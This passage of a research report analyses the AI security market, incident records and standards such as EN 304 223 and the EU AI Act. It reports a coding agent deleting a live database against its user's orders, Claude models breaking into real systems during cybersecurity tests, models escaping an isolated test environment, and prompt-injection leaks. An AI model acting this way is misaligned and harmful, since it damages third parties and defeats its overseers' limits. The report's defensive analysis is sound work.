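Some of the growth may also come from better searching, since the researchers made more use of web data for the second count and could have found companies that the first one missed. For the first count, they drew up a shortlist of 303 companies and used a language model to help classify the 268 with readable websites. Of these, 108 clearly offered protection for AI systems, and 66 of the 108 were active in the UK. Another 147 mainly used AI to improve ordinary security, which reflects the confusion of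 labels that Zeltser describes. The researchers checked about 50 of the records by hand.

Agent identities are the third-largest class in the catalogue, but only 5% of the UK suppliers, about six companies, mentioned identity and access for agents on their websites. The difference is probably partly because the catalogue contains only products, while 43% of the UK suppliers offer advice. The UK data also date from around the end of 2025, and agents have spread since then. Neither source is a reliable guide to the market as a whole.

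### Why the market is fragmented

The market is fragmented partly because tools have to be installed in different places. *AI Security Market Report* (Berthoty, 2025) describes the main options. A browser extension monitors what employees type into chatbots. A software kit that developers build into an application monitors what that application sends to its model. A proxy monitors the traffic the company routes through it, and a connection to the company's cloud account shows which models the company is running. A browser extension on the bank's staff computers would not capture a customer's question to the FAQ chatbot, and a false sensor reading at the factory might not pass through any of these tools.

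These differences will remain as the market matures. They explain why vendors need several ways to collect text, but a vendor could still send all of that text to the same detector. Better evidence that detectors are specific to their use comes from experiments in which one detector did well on some inputs and badly on others.

The catalogue gives some support to a technical explanation, because new products have appeared mainly where the assets are new. Companies that already scanned software for flaws now scan AI-generated code as well. Data security companies have extended their products to cover training data, and cloud security companies have extended theirs to cover the servers that run models. Startups had fewer opportunities in these areas. They are instead competing with established vendors to secure runtime data, orchestration tools, models and agent identities, which are less like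 older assets.

Zeltser sees established vendors absorbing the whole field, and cites a funding analysis by Mike Privette. Over three years, AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals but only 3% of the money. Privette interprets this as absorption, similar to what happened in cloud security. However, the figures don't settle whether the startups will be absorbed, because they include products that use AI for ordinary security, and because one would also expect small deals from young companies that are still independent.

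Another possible explanation is that the AI security market is young. The software half of the UK survey allows a rough test, because Pye Tait asked suppliers in the older software security market very similar questions.

| | AI security | Software security |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers aware of the relevant code of practice | 92% | 81% |
| Services sold by annual subscription | 35% | 53% |
| Services costing a customer £50,000 or more a year | 37% | 7% |
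| Suppliers who say much higher demand would lead them to offer more | about 70% | 33% |

Software security has more standard pricing and more agreement on methods, which suggests that AI security could develop the same way as it matures. However, the comparison is imperfect because large companies made up 30% of the AI sample and 5% of the software sample, and large companies probably charge more whatever they sell.

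Software security suppliers have developed familiar methods over decades, but their work has not merged into one product. DSIT divides software security into seven areas, and suppliers still cover them unevenly. Of the 1,141 suppliers, 97% offer application security but only 34% offer supply chain security. If AI security develops similarly, customers can expect the different kinds of tool to become better defined but not to merge into one.

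Weak demand may explain some of the gaps. Suppliers rated their customers' interest in secure development at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for deployment, maintenance and end of life. The services for those later stages were also the most scattered. Low demand was among the most common reasons suppliers gave for not offering a service, although they may have been reluctant to cite their own shortcomings.

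Other evidence on demand is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* covers a survey of 102 senior security leaders by SandboxAQ, a vendor with an obvious interest in the result. In the survey, 79% of organisations ran AI in production but only 6% had a comprehensive security strategy designed for it. In a poll that Berthoty published in June 2025 without giving the number of respondents, 8% of security leaders planned to work with a dedicated AI security vendor, 42% did not, and the rest answered "maybe". Berthoty thought that many were waiting for the problem to become clearer. Demand has probably grown since then. One small UK company told DSIT's researchers that it had one job testing AI systems in one year and 14 or 15 in the next.

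Few suppliers offer secure disposal, possibly because it lacks customers. Injection detectors must differ from one another for some other reason, since more than a hundred products already compete to protect runtime data.

### Whether acquisitions produce a single tool

If the market were fragmented mainly because it is young, mergers should gradually combine its many tools into a few general ones. More than one in ten of the products in the catalogue have already changed owners.

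Established companies kept buying AI security firms in 2026. In June, SailPoint, which manages staff accounts and access rights for companies, bought the agent security startup Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). In August, Anaconda, a supplier of data science software, bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance to its platform (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*). Fortinet, which is best known for firewalls, also bought Virtue AI, a purchase Kerravala (2026) discussed that month in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*.

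Larger deals followed. CrowdStrike, whose main business is protecting computers and other devices, agreed to buy the startups Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). On 4 December, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, the agent security company where Fomin works, for about $700 million (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*).

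These buyers come from different parts of the industry, and each is adding AI security to what it already sells. The likely result is several competing bundles, one built around accounts, another around network traffic and another around devices. A SailPoint customer and a Fortinet customer may both say they have an AI security platform but have quite different protection.

Otto describes the F5 deal as pairing enforcement on traffic with context about agents. F5's products can block a message on its way to an agent, but it may be impossible to tell from the message alone whether it is an attack. Zenity's products can supply information about the agent. Together they might defend the office agent better than either would alone. That would be a technical gain, but only for protecting agents, and the factory's failure model isn't an agent.

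A company can own several tools without merging them. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI, which had an injection detector and a separate scanner for model files. The two tools inspect different things, and a result for one doesn't indicate how well the other works. A customer may now be able to buy both under one contract, but the file scanner still can't find an injection in an email.

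There is some evidence of real unification. Berthoty found in 2025 that most vendors of all-in-one platforms used a single detection engine both to monitor employees' use of chatbots and to protect the company's own AI applications. However, most of these platforms were much less mature at protecting applications than dedicated products were. They have had more than a year to improve since then, and the UniGuard experiment suggests that training a guardrail on several formats can make it work across them. This kind of unification is most plausible for language models and the agents built on them, because both jobs mainly involve screening text.

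More consolidation is likely. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole expects some kinds of AI security product to last and others to become features of larger platforms. Becoming a feature doesn't necessarily make a tool more general. Zeltser gives the example of a platform with a single switch that sends a model's output through another company's safety filter. The customer sees one product, but the filter is still a separate tool with its own error rates. Two customers of the same platform could have different filters switched on, so an assessor who knows only the platform's name can't tell how well either is protected.

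## What reported security incidents show

Incident reports give some evidence of which controls organisations lacked when something went wrong, which a count of products can't provide. Even if detectors have to stay specialised, a common baseline would have prevented much of the harm if most failures came from missing ordinary controls, such as restrictions on who can reach a database. It would have prevented little if most came from gaps specific to one use. The public record suggests that missing ordinary controls caused more of the failures, but that record is small and skewed, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as an AI incident.

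### Five incidents

The table sorts five incidents by the simplest control that would probably have stopped them. A control is common to all IT if it would make sense with no AI present, common to all AI if every AI system needs it but ordinary software doesn't, and specific to the use if its content depends on the system's job. Most of the incidents involved more than one missing control, so others might sort some of them differently.

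| Incident | System | Consequence | Control | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Researchers showed that a hostile email could make it leak data | A limit on where the assistant can send information after reading a stranger's text | Specific to the use |
| Copilot cache, 2025 | Copilot | It revealed private code and working passwords or keys | Replacing exposed keys and deleting old copies | Common to all IT |
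| Replit, July 2025 | A coding agent | It deleted a company's live database | Keeping the live database out of reach of development work | Common to all IT |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A package that connects applications to language models | Tampered versions stole secrets, possibly from more than 2,500 organisations | Installing only fixed, approved versions | Common to all IT |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Claude models in cybersecurity tests | The models broke into real organisations' systems | Cutting the test machines off from the internet, and checking | Common to all IT |

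None of the five incidents depended on a control that is common to all AI but absent from ordinary IT, though five hand-picked cases aren't enough to show that such controls are unimportant.

EchoLeak is the only one of the five with no documented harm to a real organisation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists it as demonstrated rather than realised, although an earlier paper had called it a "real-world exploit". An office assistant has to read outside mail and company files to be useful, so limiting where the information can go afterwards is more practical than cutting off either source. Every office could require such a limit, but the right limit depends on the assistant's job.

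Kumar and colleagues also record a case in which Copilot returned private code from its cache, a store of saved copies. The code included secrets (passwords or keys) that still worked. Replacing the secrets would have made the leaked ones useless, and deleting the cached copies would have kept the code private. Both are ordinary security measures that many developers neglect. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to log in to services, cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public part of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. Leaks of secrets for AI services had risen by 81%. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in files that connect agents to their tools, of which 2,117 were valid.

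The LiteLLM attack began with credentials stolen through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*. On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two tampered versions of the package. LiteLLM says these were available for about 40 minutes. Other accounts give several hours, perhaps because they count until the final deletion. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

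Installing fixed versions of software components, an ordinary control, protected some of LiteLLM's customers. The company's official ready-made image does this, and customers who ran it were not affected, according to the company's statement as reproduced in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university. The same practice would have helped with postmark-mcp, an email package for agents. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), the package had 15 clean releases before one that contained code to steal email. An organisation that vetted the package once and then accepted every update would have installed the bad version.

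It is debatable whether the LiteLLM attack is an AI incident. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) classes it as one because the attackers compromised an AI system and the harm was real or continuing. Under the British distinction between AI weaknesses and software weaknesses, the attack falls under software, because attackers could do the same to a package unrelated to AI. Counting such attacks as AI incidents makes ordinary security controls look more important.

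Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the company SaaStr after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. No attacker was involved, so strictly speaking this isn't a matter of AI security, but someone who hijacked the agent could have done the same damage, and the same control would have prevented both.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested the reported cause, which was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They rebuilt the situation offline with invented data, then made a second version in which the agent's tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This is unusually good evidence, because most incident reports give a cause without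 testing it.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each test required a Claude model to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, a model reached a real company's database, with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran.

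In September, Anthropic wrote that it believed none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation is a standard control, and an assessor can check it by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment. Some victims also lacked ordinary controls, since the models got in partly through weak passwords and services that required no login.

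However, Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. In July, the company said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The open connection and the models' behaviour both contributed to the incidents, but they require different controls. A researcher classifying the incidents by cause might have chosen a different category in October than in August.

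Anthropic found that safeguards made for AI, the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5, would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The testers had left such filters off to measure what the models could do without them. A baseline that required these filters on every system would therefore have to exempt this kind of test.

Isolation isn't always an option either. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They would have needed to limit what the model could do online, and that limit would vary from test to test.

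The strength of the isolation can matter as well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test environment would have met a baseline that only required isolation.

Many similar incidents probably go undiscovered, because few organisations could search their records on the scale that Anthropic did. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the fourth incident, which the company found while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic could reach only two of the first three victims before it published its July account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

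### IBM's surveys of breached organisations

Surveys can include incidents that nobody has made public. The Ponemon Institute carries out an annual data breach study, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The 2026 edition covers the following twelve months and 602 organisations.

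IBM defines a breach as an event that could put personal, financial, medical or other confidential records at risk. An attack that made the factory's model miss a failure wouldn't count unless it also could put such records at risk. The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that reported a breach involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
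| Share of these that lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Most common type of AI incident | Compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs (30%) | The same (27%), level with cloud misconfigurations (27%) |

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, a critical reading of the 2026 edition, lists role-based access and multifactor authentication among the access controls, and any IT system can use these. The figures of 97% and 92% are weak evidence that AI breaches happen because organisations lack ordinary controls, unless we know how many other organisations lacked them too.

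IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of the 602 organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data, so about 361 did not.

Organisations with an AI breach: 602 × 0.21 ≈ 126

Of these, without access controls: 126 × 0.92 ≈ 116

Other organisations without access controls: (361 − 116) ÷ (602 − 126) ≈ 51%

So 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked the controls, compared with about half of the rest. The true difference could be larger, since some of the rest may hardly use AI. But the calculation compares answers to two different questions. People who have just dealt with a breach are also likely to decide that their controls weren't "proper", and organisations that control access to their AI may be more careful in other ways. The sample wasn't random, so its margin of error can't be calculated, and Emerging Europe points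 out that IBM sells the kinds of product that the findings support.

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) attributes many AI breaches to familiar weaknesses in the surrounding systems, based on the two types that tied as the most common in 2026. In the 2025 edition, however, attacks on the models themselves made up most of the answers. Organisations reported model inversion, which reconstructs training data, in 24% of cases, evasion in 21%, prompt injection in 17% and data poisoning in 15%. They could give more than one answer. Only about 78 organisations reported an AI breach, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful.

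Successful AI-specific attacks may also do more damage. In the 2026 edition, breaches involving model inversion cost an average of $6.07 million and those involving prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications, plug-ins and connections. A baseline of only ordinary controls might therefore prevent the most common incidents but miss some of the most expensive. These averages are probably also based on small numbers of breaches, and Ponemon extrapolates costs instead of taking them from financial accounts.

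### Counts of incidents by cause

Public catalogues contain many more incidents but rarely identify the missing control. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it covers all kinds of harm, not only security failures. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to record how agents fail, including which safeguards were present. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources did not include information on how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells agent security, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

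Wang and colleagues come closest to counting incidents by cause. They collected reports from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent built on a language model had caused harm, or achieved an attacker's goal, through its tools, and they analyzed 199 incidents. The most common cause was untrusted instructions, the category that covers prompt injection, with 82 incidents, but most of these were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker.

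The most common causes of real harm were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 incidents), and taking drastic action without a confirmation or limit (21). Separating live systems from test systems would prevent many of the wrong-target incidents at any company. Limits on drastic action depend more on the use, because someone has to decide which actions are drastic, and deleting 200 emails might be a disaster in one inbox but routine clean-up in another.

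The count probably understates attacks, because a successful data thief has reason to keep quiet, while the owner of a deleted database notices at once and may complain in public. Some of the listed causes may also be wrong, because language models assigned them from summaries of the reports. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label, but another model relabelled the 72 cases of real harm and chose the same cause in only 55. The count also leaves out predictive AI, so it provides no evidence about systems like the factory's.

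The way a study categorises incidents can determine its result. *aiAuthZ*, which proposes an authorisation system for agents, examines a different collection of 11 cases and classes seven as failures of identity or authorisation. These include cases in which a document misled the agent into doing something no authorised person had requested. Wang and colleagues would probably class some of these as untrusted instructions. Classing an incident as an identity or authorisation failure suggests an ordinary control, while classing the same incident as untrusted instructions suggests an AI-specific one.

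Wang and colleagues also tested remedies. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 tests and ran five current models on them. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the reported cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Asking the user to confirm actions prevented all the harm in the tests that used this defence. However, a program played the user and approved only what the task required, and a busy employee might approve more.

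When the researchers added a warning that named the danger and its consequence, such as that running the tests would erase the live database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 2% of sessions. When they added a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Any organisation could require such warnings for its agents, but someone who knows the particular system would have to write them.

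## What the published AI security standards require

Ordinary controls would probably have prevented many of these incidents, and a standard could require everyone to use them. Several organisations have written documents meant to do this for AI. EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the best claim to be a baseline. It was published by ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing. The standard applies to very different systems, mostly by leaving the technical decisions to whoever builds or runs them.

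### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as British guidance. In November 2023, the National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. DSIT used the guidelines to draft a voluntary code of practice. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the draft as setting baseline security requirements for all AI technologies. According to *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published*, 80% of respondents supported the approach.

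DSIT (2025) published the final code on 31 January 2025 and said it would submit the code to ETSI. That April, ETSI (2025) turned it into a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions. ETSI then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and made the specification a full European Standard in December.

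The upgrade changed the document's status more than its content. The document still has 13 principles and 72 provisions. One of the six provisions on testing differs from the April wording, and the change only specifies to whom developers release their systems.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it, and its entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU directive or regulation. But a customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract, and the AI Standards Hub, a British project, expects organisations to refer to it in procurement and supplier requirements.

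### What the 72 provisions require

The principles cover five phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Design and development account for nine of the 13 principles and 57 of the 72 provisions. The one principle for deployment is mostly about what to tell users. The two for maintenance cover updates and monitoring, and the one for end of life covers the disposal of data and models.

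In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should", so an organisation could conform while ignoring nearly a third of them. The provisions on testing and monitoring, which check whether protection works, are mostly recommendations. Only three of these ten contain a "shall", compared with 46 of the other 62. For example, ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs.

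An assessor could check some of the requirements in the same way whatever the system is for. Developers must release a cryptographic hash for each model component they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so recipients can check that their copy is genuine. Developers and operators must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, keep an inventory of their assets, and test their plans for handling and recovering from an incident. These come close to being shared controls in the strictest sense, although ETSI doesn't name a hash function or specify how often to test the plans.

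Other requirements depend on judgment. Developers must give confidential training data and model parameters "proportionate" protection. Operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but may consider cost and their own risk tolerance.

The standard also has little about particular attacks. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, and not in any provision. The most useful provision for the office agent limits its permissions on other systems to what its function needs, and requires someone to assess the risk of granting them. This limit, known as least privilege, is hard to apply to an agent that needs different permissions for every request.

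Duties fall mainly on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses. One organisation can belong to several groups. The factory belongs to all three if it trained its own model on its own records. The bank is an operator, and also a developer if it built the chatbot around another company's language model.

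This division is useful when the organisation at risk can't fix the problem itself. A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the users. The bank also has to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, but ETSI doesn't specify which ones.

It is less clear whether the standard covers the factory. ETSI's definition of an AI system covers systems that generate forecasts, and a failure prediction is a forecast. However, the scope clause mentions only systems that incorporate deep neural networks (networks with many layers), and ETSI (2026) describes the scope in the same way. Many industrial models use simpler methods, such as decision trees. The clause introduces neural networks with the word "includes", so it can be read more broadly, but a factory operator using a decision tree could reasonably argue that the standard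 wasn't written for their system.

### One requirement at the bank and at the factory

ETSI requires developers to ensure that every system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Operators must also test the system before deployment, with the developers' support. ETSI doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many times, with what tools, or how many successful attacks are acceptable.

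The bank would first have to decide what counts as a successful attack on its chatbot. JPMorgan's researchers suggested that a bank may want to treat a polite request for computer code as an injection, but another bank might not mind. It would then need a collection of attacks, and Liu's experiments suggest that results on one collection may be a poor guide to results on another. If it uses a detector, it has to set a threshold and decide how many harmless questions it will block. Suppose 3 of 500 attacks get the chatbot to give a wrong answer about fees. The bank could delay the launch to fix this, or accept it because it would probably lead to only a few complaints.

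None of those decisions would help the factory, whose model reads only numbers. The factory has to set limits for its own sensors and decide whether an attacker could reach them. If such an attack seems very unlikely, the factory might reasonably spend most of its effort testing whether someone could tamper with the maintenance records used in training. Its pass mark depends on whether a missed failure would stop production for an hour or injure someone.

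Both organisations could make these decisions carefully and conform to the standard. A second bank could arguably conform by trying twenty attacks by hand the afternoon before launch. A certificate of conformity would show that each organisation had tested its system, but not how well the system resists attack.

One provision seems much stricter, requiring developers and operators to design and implement AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Read literally, it would rule out almost any language model that reads untrusted text, since no known defence stops every prompt injection. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. An assessor therefore has to interpret "withstand" as "withstand well enough", and the standard contains no measure of what is enough.

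### The implementation guide and the conformity test

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) supplies some of the missing detail. ETSI wrote it for the April specification, but it still applies because the provisions barely changed afterwards. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, ETSI developed the guide from a British one that DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications.

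For each provision, the guide describes the threats and suggests measures for four kinds of system: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector, a large commercial language model, and a language model that anyone can download. The suggested tests differ. The chatbot's developer would test against OWASP's top ten, concentrating on instructions hidden in PDFs that users upload. The fraud detector's developer would test for evasion, for example with made-up transaction patterns.

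The bank could follow the chatbot example quite closely, but it wouldn't need the PDF test if its customers can't upload files. The factory would have more trouble because the fraud detector is the only predictive system among the four examples, and some of the advice for it doesn't apply to the factory. For example, ETSI suggests replacing exact scores with broad levels of risk to stop outsiders from working out how the detector makes decisions. But maintenance staff may need the exact probability to decide which machine to inspect first, and hiding it achieves little if outsiders can't query the model.

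The office would find even less to copy in the guide, because none of its four examples is an agent that acts on someone's mail and files. The guide does define agentic systems and list "excessive agency" among the threats.

ETSI allows organisations to meet the provisions in ways other than its examples, and to depart from a recommendation that doesn't suit their type of model. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high-risk cases, to once a year, for low-risk ones. This is sensible for a factory and a bank with different risks, but it means an assessor can't use the same schedule for both.

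The guide also excludes methods for verifying conformity. ETSI has planned a separate document on this, TS 104 216, and the standard already refers readers to it. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. Such a document could make assessments much more consistent, for example by listing the records an assessor should ask for. It would also need to specify attacks and pass marks, which the standard leaves out, to produce comparable results on resistance to attack.

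ETSI has published a general method for repeating a conformity assessment automatically. ETSI (2026) argues that a single audit is no longer enough, because AI systems change through updates, retraining and new data. For example, a chatbot that passed its tests in March may be running on a different model in June. But repeating an assessment doesn't determine which requirements it should include.

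ETSI's more specific documents have narrower subjects. When it announced the standard, ETSI promised a report applying the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. It published the report, *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), the same month. In May, it published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), which covers the platforms that AI runs on.

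Independent testing is dividing along similar lines. The standards organisation BSI has launched separate schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models, and managing risk in products (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes aren't only about security, so they are weak evidence about security controls. They do suggest that a testing organisation finds it easier to offer a scheme for one kind of system or task than one for all AI.

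### The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but its main cybersecurity requirement, in Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The same language model could be used in a high-risk system that screens job applications and in a chatbot that isn't high-risk.

Probably none of the three example systems would be high-risk as described. The bank's chatbot, which answers questions about fees, would qualify if it decided who gets a loan. The office agent might qualify if the company used it to select job applicants or evaluate staff, and the factory's model might if it served as a safety component in a regulated product. The Act also requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models, but this duty doesn't extend to every application built on them.

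Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names several attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 15 is more specific about attacks than EN 304 223, but like that standard, it leaves the choice of controls open.

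The duties for most high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

The detailed standards for the Act have been slow to arrive. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its *Conformity assessment guideline* to give companies practical recommendations until the official standards are approved. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is a draft, as the "pr" indicates.

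A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the other two official European standards organisations, is responsible for the Act's standards. If the European Commission lists a standard for the Act in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the duties that the standard covers. EN 304 223 was not written for this purpose, so a company can't rely on it for that presumption. It may still be useful preparation, because ETSI describes it as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions.

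A finished prEN 18282 could become a common baseline for high-risk systems, but those systems would not all go through the same assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, matches different procedures to different types of AI system. It also criticises the Act for relying on procedures from older product laws, because the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately account for risks specific to AI.

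### Other catalogues and guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes a longer list of controls, the *AI Controls Matrix*. The first version, published in July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and version 1.1 followed in June 2026. Seventeen of the original 18 domains, such as logging and access management, correspond to domains in the alliance's older matrix for cloud services, and only model security was new. This is further evidence that AI systems share a large core of ordinary controls, although the alliance also put some AI-specific objectives in the older domains.

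The matrix divides responsibility among cloud providers, model developers, application developers and others in the supply chain. A company can publish its own assessment, and the alliance has a scheme involving outside certification. The matrix is meant for AI in the cloud, so it suits the bank and the office better than a factory that runs a small model on its own computers. Its objectives state what each control should achieve, but the company still has to choose the settings.

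The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to threats and controls for both predictive and generative AI. It groups threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model or from attacks on the running system, and it helps readers work out which ones apply to them. ETSI lists it as a reference for ten of the 13 principles in EN 304 223. It is advisory, and a company can't be certified against it.

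OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, still in development in 2025, consists of statements for a tester to verify, at three levels of strictness. A testable baseline needs this form, but systems that satisfy the same statement can still differ greatly in how well they are protected. For example, if a statement required an agent to screen outside text for injected instructions, an agent using PIGuard and one using Horizon-Labs would both pass, even though the two detectors performed very differently in Liu's AgentDojo test. To distinguish them, the statement would have to include a minimum detection rate on a particular set of attacks, and the right set would depend on what the agent reads.

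ISO/IEC 27090, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is a guide to security threats against AI systems. In 2025 it was a full draft awaiting final approval. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security, it isn't designed for certification because it contains guidance instead of requirements.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as having an inventory of software, and the profile adds AI-related considerations and a suggested priority for each. Only one of the profile's three areas covers securing AI systems. The other two cover using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI. Each organisation decides how to achieve the outcomes, and NIST is leaving more specific controls to its overlays.

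### An audit of three AI frameworks

Vague documents could make the organisations that rely on them for protection less secure. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (February 2025) tried to measure this problem in three frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, and an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The paper acknowledges that none of these is a security standard, but argues that many organisations use them as if they were.

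Five researchers read the frameworks line by line, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They found 136 of these "concerns" and agreed closely on them. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. Four industry experts checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones, and the researchers dropped those the experts rejected.

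Some of the concerns raised in the audit are reasonable. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the British toolkit recommends mapping where data goes but doesn't require it. The audit is older than ETSI's EN 304 223, but the same method would probably have flagged that standard's "proportionate" protections too.

The scores are much less convincing. According to the paper, 69.23% of the risks identified in NIST's framework remain unaddressed, compared with 75% for the EU list and 80% for the British toolkit. The formula behind these figures is

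gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100%

The formula gives the percentage of the researchers' concerns about a framework that they rated as serious. It doesn't measure whether the framework addresses a risk. A framework with one serious flaw and no others would score 100%, while one with a hundred flaws, half of them serious, would score 50%.

The percentages also don't match the ratings reported elsewhere in the paper, which give these results:

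NIST's framework: 49 ÷ 78 ≈ 63%

EU list: 17 ÷ 28 ≈ 61%

British toolkit: 19 ÷ 30 ≈ 63%

The three barely differ on these figures. The mismatch may come from using one cut-off for the labels and another for the scores. The paper's discussion also gives a different figure for NIST, 56.41%, and one of its tables swaps the counts for NIST and the EU list.

Another score is supposed to show which causes contribute most to the risk. The researchers calculated each cause's share of the total risk score and reported an average of 0.33 for the EU list and 0.25 for the other two. Because the shares always add up to 1, their average depends only on the number of causes, which was three for the EU list and four for each of the others. The higher average therefore doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the EU list's problems are concentrated in poorly defined processes.

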